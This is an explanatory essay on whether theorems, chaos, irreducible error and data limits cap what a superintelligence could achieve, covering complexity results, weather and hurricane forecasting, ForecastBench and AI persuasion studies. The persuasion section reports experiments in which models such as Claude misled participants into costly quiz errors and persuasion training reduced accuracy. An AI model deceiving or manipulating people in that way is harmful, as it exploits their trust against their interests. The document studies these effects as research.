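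Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems come closer to ruling out individual answers. If a list of axioms is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, a program that searches for a contradiction in it will never stop, but nobody can prove this from those axioms alone. A superintelligence could add axioms, though it would need a reason to trust them, and the same limit would apply to the longer list. Few practical tasks depend on questions like this.

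In 1953, Henry Rice extended Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. For example, a checker that could always tell whether a program will ever print a password would solve the halting problem. Removing a program's own output and adding a last line that prints the password creates a new program that prints the password if and only if the original stops. Engineers can avoid this difficulty by writing programs that are easy to check, such as those with no loop that could run indefinitely, and rejecting the rest.

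Other theorems concern speed. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that fast. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most specialists believe that P and NP are different. If they are, no method can quickly solve every case of an NP-hard problem.

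Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities is NP-hard, but in 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 points, a problem that came from laying out a computer chip. Finding a chain's lowest-energy shape is also NP-hard in simple models of proteins. Real proteins fold anyway, many in under a second, because evolution kept chains that fold reliably. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts many of their shapes accurately, and it doesn't have to handle the contrived chains that make the general problem hard.

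### Two readings of the theorems

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list more than forty such results and sort them by what makes the task impossible. The reasons include the limits of deduction (as in the theorems of Turing and Rice), the limits of generalising from experience, different causes that produce identical data, conflicts between goals, and calculations that would take too long. Brcic and Yampolskiy believe that research on AI safety should start from these limits and work inwards towards current technology.

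The claims in Brcic and Yampolskiy's table are weaker than its headings suggest. "Uncontrollability of AI" is marked as proved only "under degenerate conditions", and "unpredictability of superhuman AI" has a query about the definition of superhuman. Several other entries have no proof. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security, which is much weaker than saying that security is impossible. Many of the results also restrict the people who oversee an AI more than the AI itself. If no general test can show that a program is safe to release, that is a problem for its makers but doesn't limit what the program can do.

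*10 quick takes about AGI* takes the opposite position, that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what an AI could do. A system might find a shortcut in the particular case, accept an approximate answer, or avoid the problem altogether. When a reader suggested that intelligence must eventually come down to trying possibilities, the reply was that people design engines and processors without trying every design. Another reader objected that errors from approximation accumulate, which is a fair point about long plans. If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time, and nobody checks along the way, the whole plan works only 37% of the time. A planner who notices and corrects mistakes will do much better.

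According to the same discussion, even a superintelligence probably couldn't break some ciphers. Banks and armies depend on those ciphers, so "no practical bearing" is too strong. Cryptographers look for problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key, so the usual tactic of looking for an easier case doesn't help an attacker. They don't rely on NP-hardness, because it concerns only the worst case, and a cipher that was hard to break only in its worst case would be useless.

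One way to tell whether a theorem blocks a task is to check whether the task requires success in every case. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no way of combining voters' rankings meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. A superintelligence could never design a voting system that meets them all, but Arrow's theorem would not stop it from designing one that most citizens would prefer to their present system. Nor does any theorem discussed here prevent a drug from lowering deaths from 10% to 8%.

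Genewein and colleagues divide the limits on a superintelligence into six groups. The right-hand column below, which is not in their table, gives the most that each group could rule out by itself.

| Group | Their examples | What it could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, Landauer's principle, Bremermann's limit on computing speed, the Bekenstein bound on stored information | Machines and methods that exceed the bounds |
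| Real time | Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather that nobody can simulate well enough | Results before the experiment has run |
| Physical manipulation | Arrangements of matter that need infinite space or energy; the time that building takes | Some objects for ever, others by a given date |
| Ignorance and control | Incomplete knowledge, measurements of finite precision | Perfect prediction and perfect control |
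| Complexity theory | P, NP and a larger class called PSPACE | A fast method for every case, if the classes differ |
| Logic | Gödel's theorems, the halting problem | A method that settles every question |

Bremermann's limit is an older estimate of the same kind as the Margolus–Levitin bound. Under the Bekenstein bound, a kilogram of matter in a ball 10 centimetres in radius can hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. Genewein and colleagues add that limits from complexity theory are often worst-case bounds, and that approximate solutions frequently do far better in practice.

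### Assumptions that nobody had proved

The row on complexity theory depends on unproven assumptions. Proving that no fast method exists for a problem is very difficult, so computer scientists usually assume that certain problems are hard and work out what follows. Several of the best-known assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026.

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps. Finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points takes about *n*³ steps by the textbook method. After decades of work on both problems, researchers had found only improvements too small to change the exponents. Many came to assume that the exponents couldn't be lowered, and used this assumption to explain why they were stuck on dozens of other problems.

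*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponent in the running time of 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and of APSP from 3 to 2.9995. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. Claude also checked the main results in the proof-checking language Lean. The algorithm multiplies two long, thin grids of numbers but computes only the entries that the problem needs. It adapts a 1982 method based on a 1981 algebraic identity, so the ideas had been available for more than forty years before anyone combined them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried something similar with a different identity and failed.

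The practical gain is tiny. For a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps. The saving would reach 50% only with around 10³⁷⁶ numbers, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. These figures exclude the new method's fixed overhead, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous".

The change in principle is larger. Researchers had shown that a faster method for 3SUM or shortest routes would speed up many other problems, and had taken this as evidence that all of them were hard. Because of those same links, the improvement now speeds up other problems, including comparing two tree-shaped structures, as biologists do with RNA. For some other problems, the evidence that they were hard is gone, but no faster method has followed. For example, it is now an open question whether there is a faster method than the standard one for finding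 three points on a line among *n* points in a plane.

Earlier researchers proved that 3SUM needs about *n*² steps, but only for algorithms restricted to certain simple comparisons. Those proofs are still correct, and they don't apply to the new algorithm because it uses other operations.

A few weeks later a more important assumption fell. In 3-SAT, a problem has *n* variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The question is whether some assignment satisfies every condition. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that the time needed grows like 2 to the power of some constant times *n*. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on 26 October that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic refuted it as well. Brunner, Demaine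 and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

Nobody will run this algorithm either, because it beats the best older methods only on impossibly large problems. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated that, even after Majdoddin's improvements, a general 3-SAT problem would need about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with some 2.6 billion digits, before Anthropic's method came out ahead. Majdoddin also calculated that no algorithm built on the same plan would gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a usable method would need a new idea rather than a better constant.

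Hundreds of published results depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues show that many still hold, almost unchanged, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a weaker conjecture from 1990. This conjecture rules out running times such as 2 to the power of *n*⁰·⁹⁹, which the new algorithm doesn't achieve. But some impossibility results no longer hold. Researchers had used the old hypothesis to argue that no algorithm of a certain speed exists for Cluster Editing, the problem of sorting a network into separate groups with as few changes as possible. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) provides one. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds no such gain for several problems whose solution has to form a single connected piece of a network.

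P versus NP was still open at the end of November 2026, but on 23 November the two companies proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. It concerns formulas made of additions and multiplications, and according to Aaronson, researchers had regarded it as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the permanent of a grid of numbers has no reasonably small formula-like circuit, although the determinant, a very similar quantity, does.

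AI systems have proved limits as well as removed them. The clearest case is matrix multiplication, the basic operation in much of computing. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports OpenAI's proof that the best possible exponent for it is exactly 9/4. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the exponent was 2, so they had expected faster algorithms than the proof allows. This result belongs alongside the 3SUM result in any discussion of whether experts are too quick to call things impossible.

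### A warning about ciphers

Unproved assumptions matter most in cryptography, where people rely on them to protect money and secrets. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, working separately, had found mathematical flaws in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure. The researchers found the flaws while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, did not name the affected systems, and are keeping their methods secret. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

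According to the statement, the weaknesses "have always existed". A claim that no superintelligence could break those systems would therefore have been wrong from the start, even though decades of failed attacks seemed to support it. Failed attacks are evidence that a system is secure, and cryptographers have little else to go on. But that evidence comes from the people and machines that have tried so far, so it counts for less against a much more capable attacker.

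Both companies are moving their own systems to the US government's post-quantum standards, which its standards agency, NIST, chose to withstand quantum computers. They brought the change forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The newer standards depend on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. But nobody has proved that this mathematics is hard to attack either, and HAWK, the signature scheme that Claude helped to weaken in July, was also meant to withstand quantum computers. The claim that no superintelligence can break a particular cipher therefore holds only if the mathematical problem behind it really is hard.

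A claim that a cipher is secure often needs to say until when. A hospital that discovers a weakness in its cipher can encrypt its records again with a better one, but it can't protect copies that somebody took years ago and kept until there was a way to read them.

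## The view that some tasks have a ceiling near human performance

Some writers claim that people already perform certain tasks almost as well as possible, so a superintelligence could improve on them only slightly. They doubt, for example, that it would forecast elections much better than people do, even though no law of physics limits how accurate such forecasts can be.

Heninger and Johnson point out that a task can leave little room to improve on human performance either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. The disagreement is only about which hard tasks belong in the second group and how anyone could know.

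### Error that no forecaster can remove

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for such ceilings in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI far outperforms people at chess, but they think few real-world tasks are like chess. They argue that many other areas have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the thing being predicted, and that people are already near that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple software. They also predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest.

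Irreducible error depends on what the forecaster knows. For the disease that kills 10% of patients within five years, a doctor's records might contain nothing that distinguishes the patients who will die from those who won't. The best forecast for every patient is then 10%. Forecasters often grade such probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A doctor who says 10% for everyone scores 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, and one who says 20% for everyone scores 0.10. A superintelligence with the same records can't expect to beat 0.09.

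If a blood test then divides the patients into two equal groups, one with an 18% risk and the other with a 2% risk, the best possible score drops to about 0.084. The irreducible error is smaller because the forecaster knows more about the same patients.

In general, if *Y* is the outcome, *X* is the available information and *f*(*X*) is the forecast, then

expected squared error = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²].

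The first term is the irreducible error, which is how much outcomes still vary among cases that look identical to the forecaster. The second is the error the forecaster adds by not making the best use of the information. More intelligence can reduce only the second term. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore holds only if the first term is large and the second is already small for skilled people. A track record gives only the sum of the two terms. If a team of forecasters averages 0.08, the best possible score might be 0.075 or 0.03, and we can't tell which from the team's results alone.

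The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects very fast AI progress, accepts that irreducible error exists but sees no reason to put it at the human level. Evolution did not select people for accurate probabilistic forecasting, and their ability varies widely, so the best forecaster in a city will usually beat the best in a village. The reply suggests that someone looking for the ceiling in 1980 would have put it at professional pundits, in 2010 at individual "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified), and in 2020 at teams of superforecasters.

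This history is a good reason to distrust any particular guess about the ceiling, but records can also keep falling near a limit. The men's 100-metre record fell from 9.95 seconds in 1968 to 9.58 in 2009, an improvement of less than 4% in four decades. How much each new method adds matters more than whether it sets a record. The AI Futures Project concedes that there may not be much room left for improvement in forecasting, and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose a good example.

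Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people acting with its help. People once made a similar argument about chess. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted games in which a person and a computer played as a team, and for some years such teams beat computers playing alone. As the programs improved, the person stopped adding anything. Comparing AI with people who use it can therefore hide when the people stop contributing.

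### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, offers a more general version of the idea. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he set out to define intelligence in a way that allows machines to be compared with each other and with people. He treats it as a kind of efficiency, measured by how much skill at new tasks a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge.

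In posts from March 2026, Chollet also wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower, because at some point the ball is so round that further improvement hardly matters. He grants that clever people aren't quite at the bound and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools. The economist Noah Smith quotes the posts in an essay that Asia Times republished.

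Efficiency has a maximum, but how much an AI could improve on people depends on how close they already are to it. If a scientist extracts 80% of the useful information in a set of measurements, a perfect reasoner could extract only 1.25 times as much. If the scientist extracts 1%, a perfect reasoner could extract 100 times as much. Chollet's picture includes no estimate of how close people are to the maximum, and there is no reason for it to be the same in every field.

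Smith is sympathetic to Chollet. He writes that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when discussing mathematics but would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch, and that perhaps nobody could do much better at that. Smith also gives a reason to think people may be far from the ceiling on other tasks. Some regularities, which he calls "cloud laws", may be too complicated for one person to grasp or explain to a colleague, but a machine could still use them. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind human conversation, with little success, and then language models learned to converse without anyone writing the principles down. A large team of experts doesn't solve this problem, because members can pass on only what they can put into words.

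### What chaos does to a forecast

Weather is a good place to test these ideas, because meteorologists have both a theory of the ceiling and decades of scores.

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. An initial error δ becomes δe^(λt) after time *t*, where λ is the growth rate, called the Lyapunov exponent. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance Δ, then it stays useful for a time

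*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Because of the logarithm, even large improvements in measurement extend the forecast only modestly. Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller adds about twenty days, because the error takes about ten doublings to grow back to its original size. Another thousandfold improvement adds another twenty days. Extending the forecast by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate than the original ones.

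*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) illustrates this by repeatedly squaring a number and subtracting 1.9. If the number is a position in metres and each step takes a second, a starting error of one ten-billionth of a metre ruins the forecast after 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more precisely extends the forecast to 74 seconds. Even precision at the Planck length, the smallest distance physicists think has any meaning, would extend it to only about three times the original 49 seconds.

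The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. That doesn't follow, because a small advantage in foresight can produce a large advantage in results, as the paper's own examples show. A trader who can see the market five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate it. A chess player who finds a better move than the opponent only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60–70% of games. The calculation also starts from measurements accurate to the width of an atom, and people have no measurements of an economy or an army that are nearly as precise.

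Some things about a chaotic system can still be forecast. In the example above, the number always stays between −2 and 2, however inaccurately someone measures the starting value. Three years from now, July in Paris will almost certainly be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such patterns, but they add that in some systems even the averages shift unpredictably.

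### Lorenz's reason for a finite horizon

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that better measurements can't extend weather forecasts indefinitely, although the formula above implies they could. Small swirls of air change faster than large ones, so errors in measuring them grow faster too. An error in the smallest swirls spoils the forecast of slightly larger ones, then of still larger ones, and eventually of whole storms.

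The time this takes can be finite even if the first error is as small as anyone likes. Suppose the last step, from medium-sized weather systems to the largest, takes five days, and that each step down to swirls of half the size takes 0.63 times as long, as one standard theory of turbulence implies. The total is

5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

The five days are only for illustration. Measuring ever smaller swirls would bring the forecast closer to 13.5 days but never past it. This limit is the predictability horizon, beyond which a forecast is no better than the long-run average for the time of year. Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, propose a mechanism of this type, in which smaller errors grow faster. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* couples a fast chaotic system to a slow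 one and shows that the slow system's horizon depends on how large an error the forecaster will tolerate.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days and extrapolated the limit from that rate. Later models gave somewhat longer limits, such as 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Lorenz eventually acknowledged that his 1969 model left out important processes.

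### A month of weather, found in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in weather observations. They cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a longer version with 61 starting dates, the adjusted forecasts remained practically useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33.

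Finding the right starting conditions required knowing the outcome, so these were not forecasts in the usual sense. The adjustments may also have made up for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting errors in the observations. To check, Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather. At four days the error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the improvement was therefore real, but much of it was probably specific to GraphCast.

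A further difficulty is that AI weather models don't reproduce the process that Lorenz described. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They trained AI models on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A model trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than a model trained on the full data. Its errors also grew about eight times more slowly than those in the true system. The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather. The version that forecasts in one-day steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days.

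Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that AI models learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without picking up the small motions' errors. This explains why the models forecast well, but it weakens them as a test of Lorenz's limit. A starting point that leads GraphCast to the right weather a month later may exist only because GraphCast lacks the fast-growing errors of the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that those small errors may have little effect on large weather systems. Both explanations fit the results so far.

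Newer models haven't resolved this. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four AI models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of the smallest errors. The failure was clearest in NeuralGCM, which started with too little small-scale variation and never developed enough. The test used a single starting date, in June 2021.

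One supposed ceiling on weather forecasting also turned out not to exist. By an older estimate, forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, and Lorenz was sceptical of the approach too. AI models now do it with about forty years of records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that the estimate assumed a forecaster would search the records for a past day almost identical to today and copy what happened next. The AI models use a different method, which the estimate didn't rule out.

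### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasts improved slowly for decades, and then AI improved them quickly. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, for storms in 2023 and 2024, the company's model predicted path, strength and extent three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. At the previous rate of progress, that gain would have taken about ten years. An outside comparison for the 2025 season, which TechSpot describes as preliminary, found that the model's five-day position forecasts were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US government model.

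Nobody fully understands how DeepMind's model predicts a storm's strength. It works from a grid of squares 28 kilometres wide, although meteorologists thought such predictions required a very detailed picture of the storm's core. The model learned from nearly 5,000 past storms and from global weather records. These data therefore already contained the information it needed, but the best earlier methods weren't extracting it. The second term in the formula for expected error was larger than the experts thought.

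Hurricane intensity forecasts may still have a ceiling on their accuracy. *Detecting chaos in hurricane intensity* (Kieu, Cai and Fan, 2021) estimated that once a hurricane reaches its maximum strength, errors in forecasting that strength double every one to five hours, which limits useful prediction to about 18–24 hours. The paper concluded that no system could keep reducing the errors indefinitely. DeepMind's three-day results don't contradict this, because a forecaster may be able to tell that a storm will be very strong on Thursday without being able to predict how its winds will rise and fall that day. The average error can keep shrinking until only the error from those fluctuations is left.

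### Why life outcomes resist prediction

People's lives are harder to predict than storms, at least from survey data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children in more than 4,000 American families at age 15. These included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether it was short of necessities. The teams used data from a study that had followed the families since the children were born, with almost 13,000 variables up to age nine. The organisers held back some of the outcomes to score the predictions.

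The researchers scored the predictions on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Complicated machine-learning methods did little better than a simple formula with four variables that sociologists had chosen in advance. The teams' predictions resembled one another more than they resembled the actual outcomes, and almost every team made large errors on the same families.

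This is better evidence of a ceiling than one team's failure would be, because so many people tried different methods on the same data and got similar results. But the ceiling applies only to those data. The teams had the outcomes of only about 2,000 families to learn from, which is very few for 13,000 variables. With a million families, the same methods might have found patterns that were undetectable in the smaller sample.

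Ian Lundberg, Salganik and others interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed, and published the results in 2024. They separated the causes of error into two groups. Some error is irreducible with the survey data, because an important event happened after the last interview, nobody had asked about it, or the answer was too vague. The rest is learning error, which comes from having too few examples or the wrong type of model. A superintelligence could reduce some of the learning error, but it couldn't deduce from a survey of nine-year-olds that a parent would die when the child was twelve.

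Richer records can improve predictions. In 2023 a team in Denmark trained a model on national registers covering about six million people, with dated records of jobs, incomes and medical visits. The model predicted early deaths better than older methods did. The data and the outcome differed from those in the Fragile Families Challenge, so the two results don't conflict. They suggest that anyone who calls human lives unpredictable should specify which outcome and which records they mean.

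### Machines against superforecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction is easier to test because forecasts can be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI models and people for the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in its training data. In October 2025 the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The best models had already overtaken the public.

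During 2026 the gap to the superforecasters was still about 20%, and the institute's straight-line extrapolation had the models catching up around the middle of 2027. The October 2025 extrapolation had them catching up in late 2026, so the expected date has slipped by more than half a year. This slip is weak evidence that models slow down as they approach a ceiling, because the original estimate had a margin of error of more than a year.

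Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments for AI systems, and in mid-2025 teams of professional forecasters were still beating the best of these systems. That summer, a system from the start-up Mantic came eighth in a Metaculus contest with hundreds of mostly human entrants. Luck affects the ranking in such a contest, but no AI system had finished so high before.

The prediction has not failed yet, but it is less precise than it looks. An AI that only matched superforecasters wouldn't refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor say only that AI won't do meaningfully better. They acknowledge that they haven't decided how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as stating probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. ForecastBench also mixes questions about politics with others about share prices and economic statistics, so an AI could beat superforecasters overall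 without being better at forecasting geopolitics.

Even with a clear rule, judging the prediction would take a lot of data. Suppose an AI's true Brier score is 0.01 better than a human team's, and the difference varies by about 0.1 either way on a typical question. Distinguishing this advantage from luck would take around 400 independent questions. A year has far fewer major elections, and their results aren't independent, so a few famous successes won't be enough to judge the prediction.

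### Persuading people to act against their interest

The second prediction is harder to test because most experiments measure what people say after a conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise earlier tests on these grounds. In some, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, the most they could lose was a £20 bonus, which they gave to charity, and people donate to charity voluntarily.

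The main experiments of 2025 were much larger, but most have the same weakness.

| Experiment | Design | Result | Costly action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 people in short online debates with a person or GPT-4 | With personal details about its opponent, GPT-4 was the more persuasive in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner | No, stated agreement only |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 models, 707 political issues | Training for persuasion made models more convincing and less accurate | No, stated attitudes only |
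| Lin and colleagues | More than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot about the 2024 election | A chatbot supporting Harris moved Trump voters about 4 points on a 100-point scale | No, preferences and not votes |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 1,242 people in a study of paid quizzes, with a person or Claude trying to influence the answers | Claude's advice prevailed about 8 percentage points more often than the human persuaders' | Yes, a small bonus |

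The quiz experiment comes closest to testing the prediction. The human persuaders earned money if they succeeded, so they had a reason to try. When Claude argued for wrong answers, people made more mistakes and lost part of their bonus. But they believed the advice, so they didn't realise they were acting against their interest. Misleading someone about a fact is different from persuading them to do something they know will hurt them. Both matter in practice, and fraud mostly works by deception.

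The human persuaders in these studies were mostly ordinary participants, whereas the prediction is about trained ones. A fair test would compare an AI with experienced salespeople or fundraisers, with participants risking something they would miss. Researchers can't ethically arrange for people to lose their savings, so better evidence may have to come from records of real fraud. Press reports have linked chatbots to several suicides. If the chatbots did contribute, AI can help push a vulnerable person to suicide, but people have done that too, and these cases don't show whether AI is more persuasive.

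Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain could protect people from manipulation, because even a superintelligence couldn't predict how a given person would respond in some circumstances. That would make long-term control of a particular person difficult. Chaos offers a population much less protection, because a fraudster who contacts a million people only needs enough of them to reply and doesn't need to know which ones will. A persuader can also watch the reaction and try again, unlike a forecaster who must commit to one number.

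The AI Futures Project makes the same objection about persuasion as it does about forecasting. It argues that someone who had met only the people in their own village couldn't have imagined anyone as charismatic as Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs, so the most persuasive people we know of are a poor guide to the limit.

### Telling a ceiling from a plateau

A long period without improvement is weak evidence of a ceiling. In CASP, a protein shape prediction contest held every two years, the best methods scored around 40 out of 100 on the hardest targets for about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored almost 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. The public databases and the proteins' sequences already contained the information needed to predict the shapes, but the earlier methods weren't using it.

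The most direct way to find a ceiling is to compare cases that look identical to the forecaster. If two families have the same survey answers, nobody could use the survey to predict a difference in how their children turn out. With enough such pairs, the correlation between their outcomes equals the highest score anyone could reach on the scale used in the Fragile Families Challenge. A correlation of 0.2 would mean that the best teams had already reached the ceiling, and 0.6 would mean that they had explained only a third of the predictable variation. With 13,000 variables, no two families match exactly, so researchers would have to accept near matches, which would make the estimate too low if the remaining differences matter. Lorenz had the same problem when he searched weather records for two nearly alike days and found no close matches.

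Where matching is impossible, the next best evidence of a ceiling is that very different methods stop at the same score and make the same mistakes, and that more computing power, examples and time no longer help. The evidence is stronger if a theory predicted the level in advance, as Lorenz's does in principle for weather. Another check is to average several forecasters' answers. If the average beats every one of them, each forecaster was missing something that was possible to know. In geopolitical forecasting, averages of superforecasters usually beat individual superforecasters, so the individuals are not at the ceiling, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor specify teams.

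If AI forecasters caught up with superforecasters, and several later generations of models, each much better than the last at mathematics and programming, all stayed near the superforecasters' score with the same information, that would be good evidence that forecasting had little room left for improvement. If the models instead kept improving at the same rate as before, that would show that the superforecasters had plateaued below the limit. A model that beat them by reading satellite images or private messages would show neither, because it would have had more information than they did.

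## The view that some answers need data that thinking cannot supply

Suppose that people who take a certain vitamin live longer than people who don't. The vitamin may be good for them, or people who look after themselves may be more likely to take it. If both explanations predict the same medical records, studying the records harder won't reveal which is true. A trial that gives the vitamin to people picked at random could help settle the question.

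Some writers think many important questions can't be answered without new data, so a superintelligence would have to wait for observations just as people do. Their opponents agree that some questions need new data, but think a good enough reasoner could learn far more than we do from existing data.

### When the evidence favours neither side

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds between two explanations, A and B:

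new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true).

Suppose the odds are 3 to 1 against the vitamin explanation. If the records are equally probable under both explanations, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1, whoever does the calculation. There may be good reasons for the original odds, such as the failure of other vitamins, but the records add nothing to those reasons.

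Thinking can still help, because it may reveal a case where the two explanations predict different data. If a factory once left the vitamin out of a batch by mistake, one explanation predicts that the people who took those pills gained nothing, and the other predicts that they gained as much as usual. A superintelligence might find a record of that batch in the company's files. Thinking can also produce a new theory that existing data already support. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, gives the right figure.

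A good reasoner also chooses better tests. Suppose one of 1,024 bottles contains poison, a test takes a month, and one test can cover a mixture of many bottles. Someone who tests the bottles one at a time may need 1,023 tests, but someone who numbers them in binary and makes a mixture for each digit, using the bottles that have a 1 in that position, needs only ten and can run them all in the same month. But nobody can be sure of finding the poison with nine tests, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 combinations.

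### The fastest anyone could learn

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length, and uses the weighted average to predict what comes next. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible intelligence score, learns in this way. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, give Solomonoff's main result as

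Σₜ E[Σₓ (*M*ₜ(*x*) − *μ*ₜ(*x*))²] ≤ *K*(*μ*) ln 2.

Here *μ*ₜ(*x*) is the true probability that observation number *t* will be *x*, and *M*ₜ(*x*) is the learner's estimate of it. E is the average over everything the learner might observe, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The left side adds up the learner's squared errors over all time. The total is finite, and it is small if the world follows simple rules.

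Suppose a 500-bit program generates a series of yes-or-no observations without any randomness. The learner will make at most about 500 wrong predictions and then be right forever. Chernov and colleagues explain that one can't expect better, since each observation gives the learner at most one bit of information.

The formula guarantees how well one learner does, and *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that no predictor of any kind makes significantly fewer errors. Some errors are unavoidable. For example, if the next ten yes-or-no observations could form any of 1,024 patterns, every predictor would guess all ten wrong for at least one pattern.

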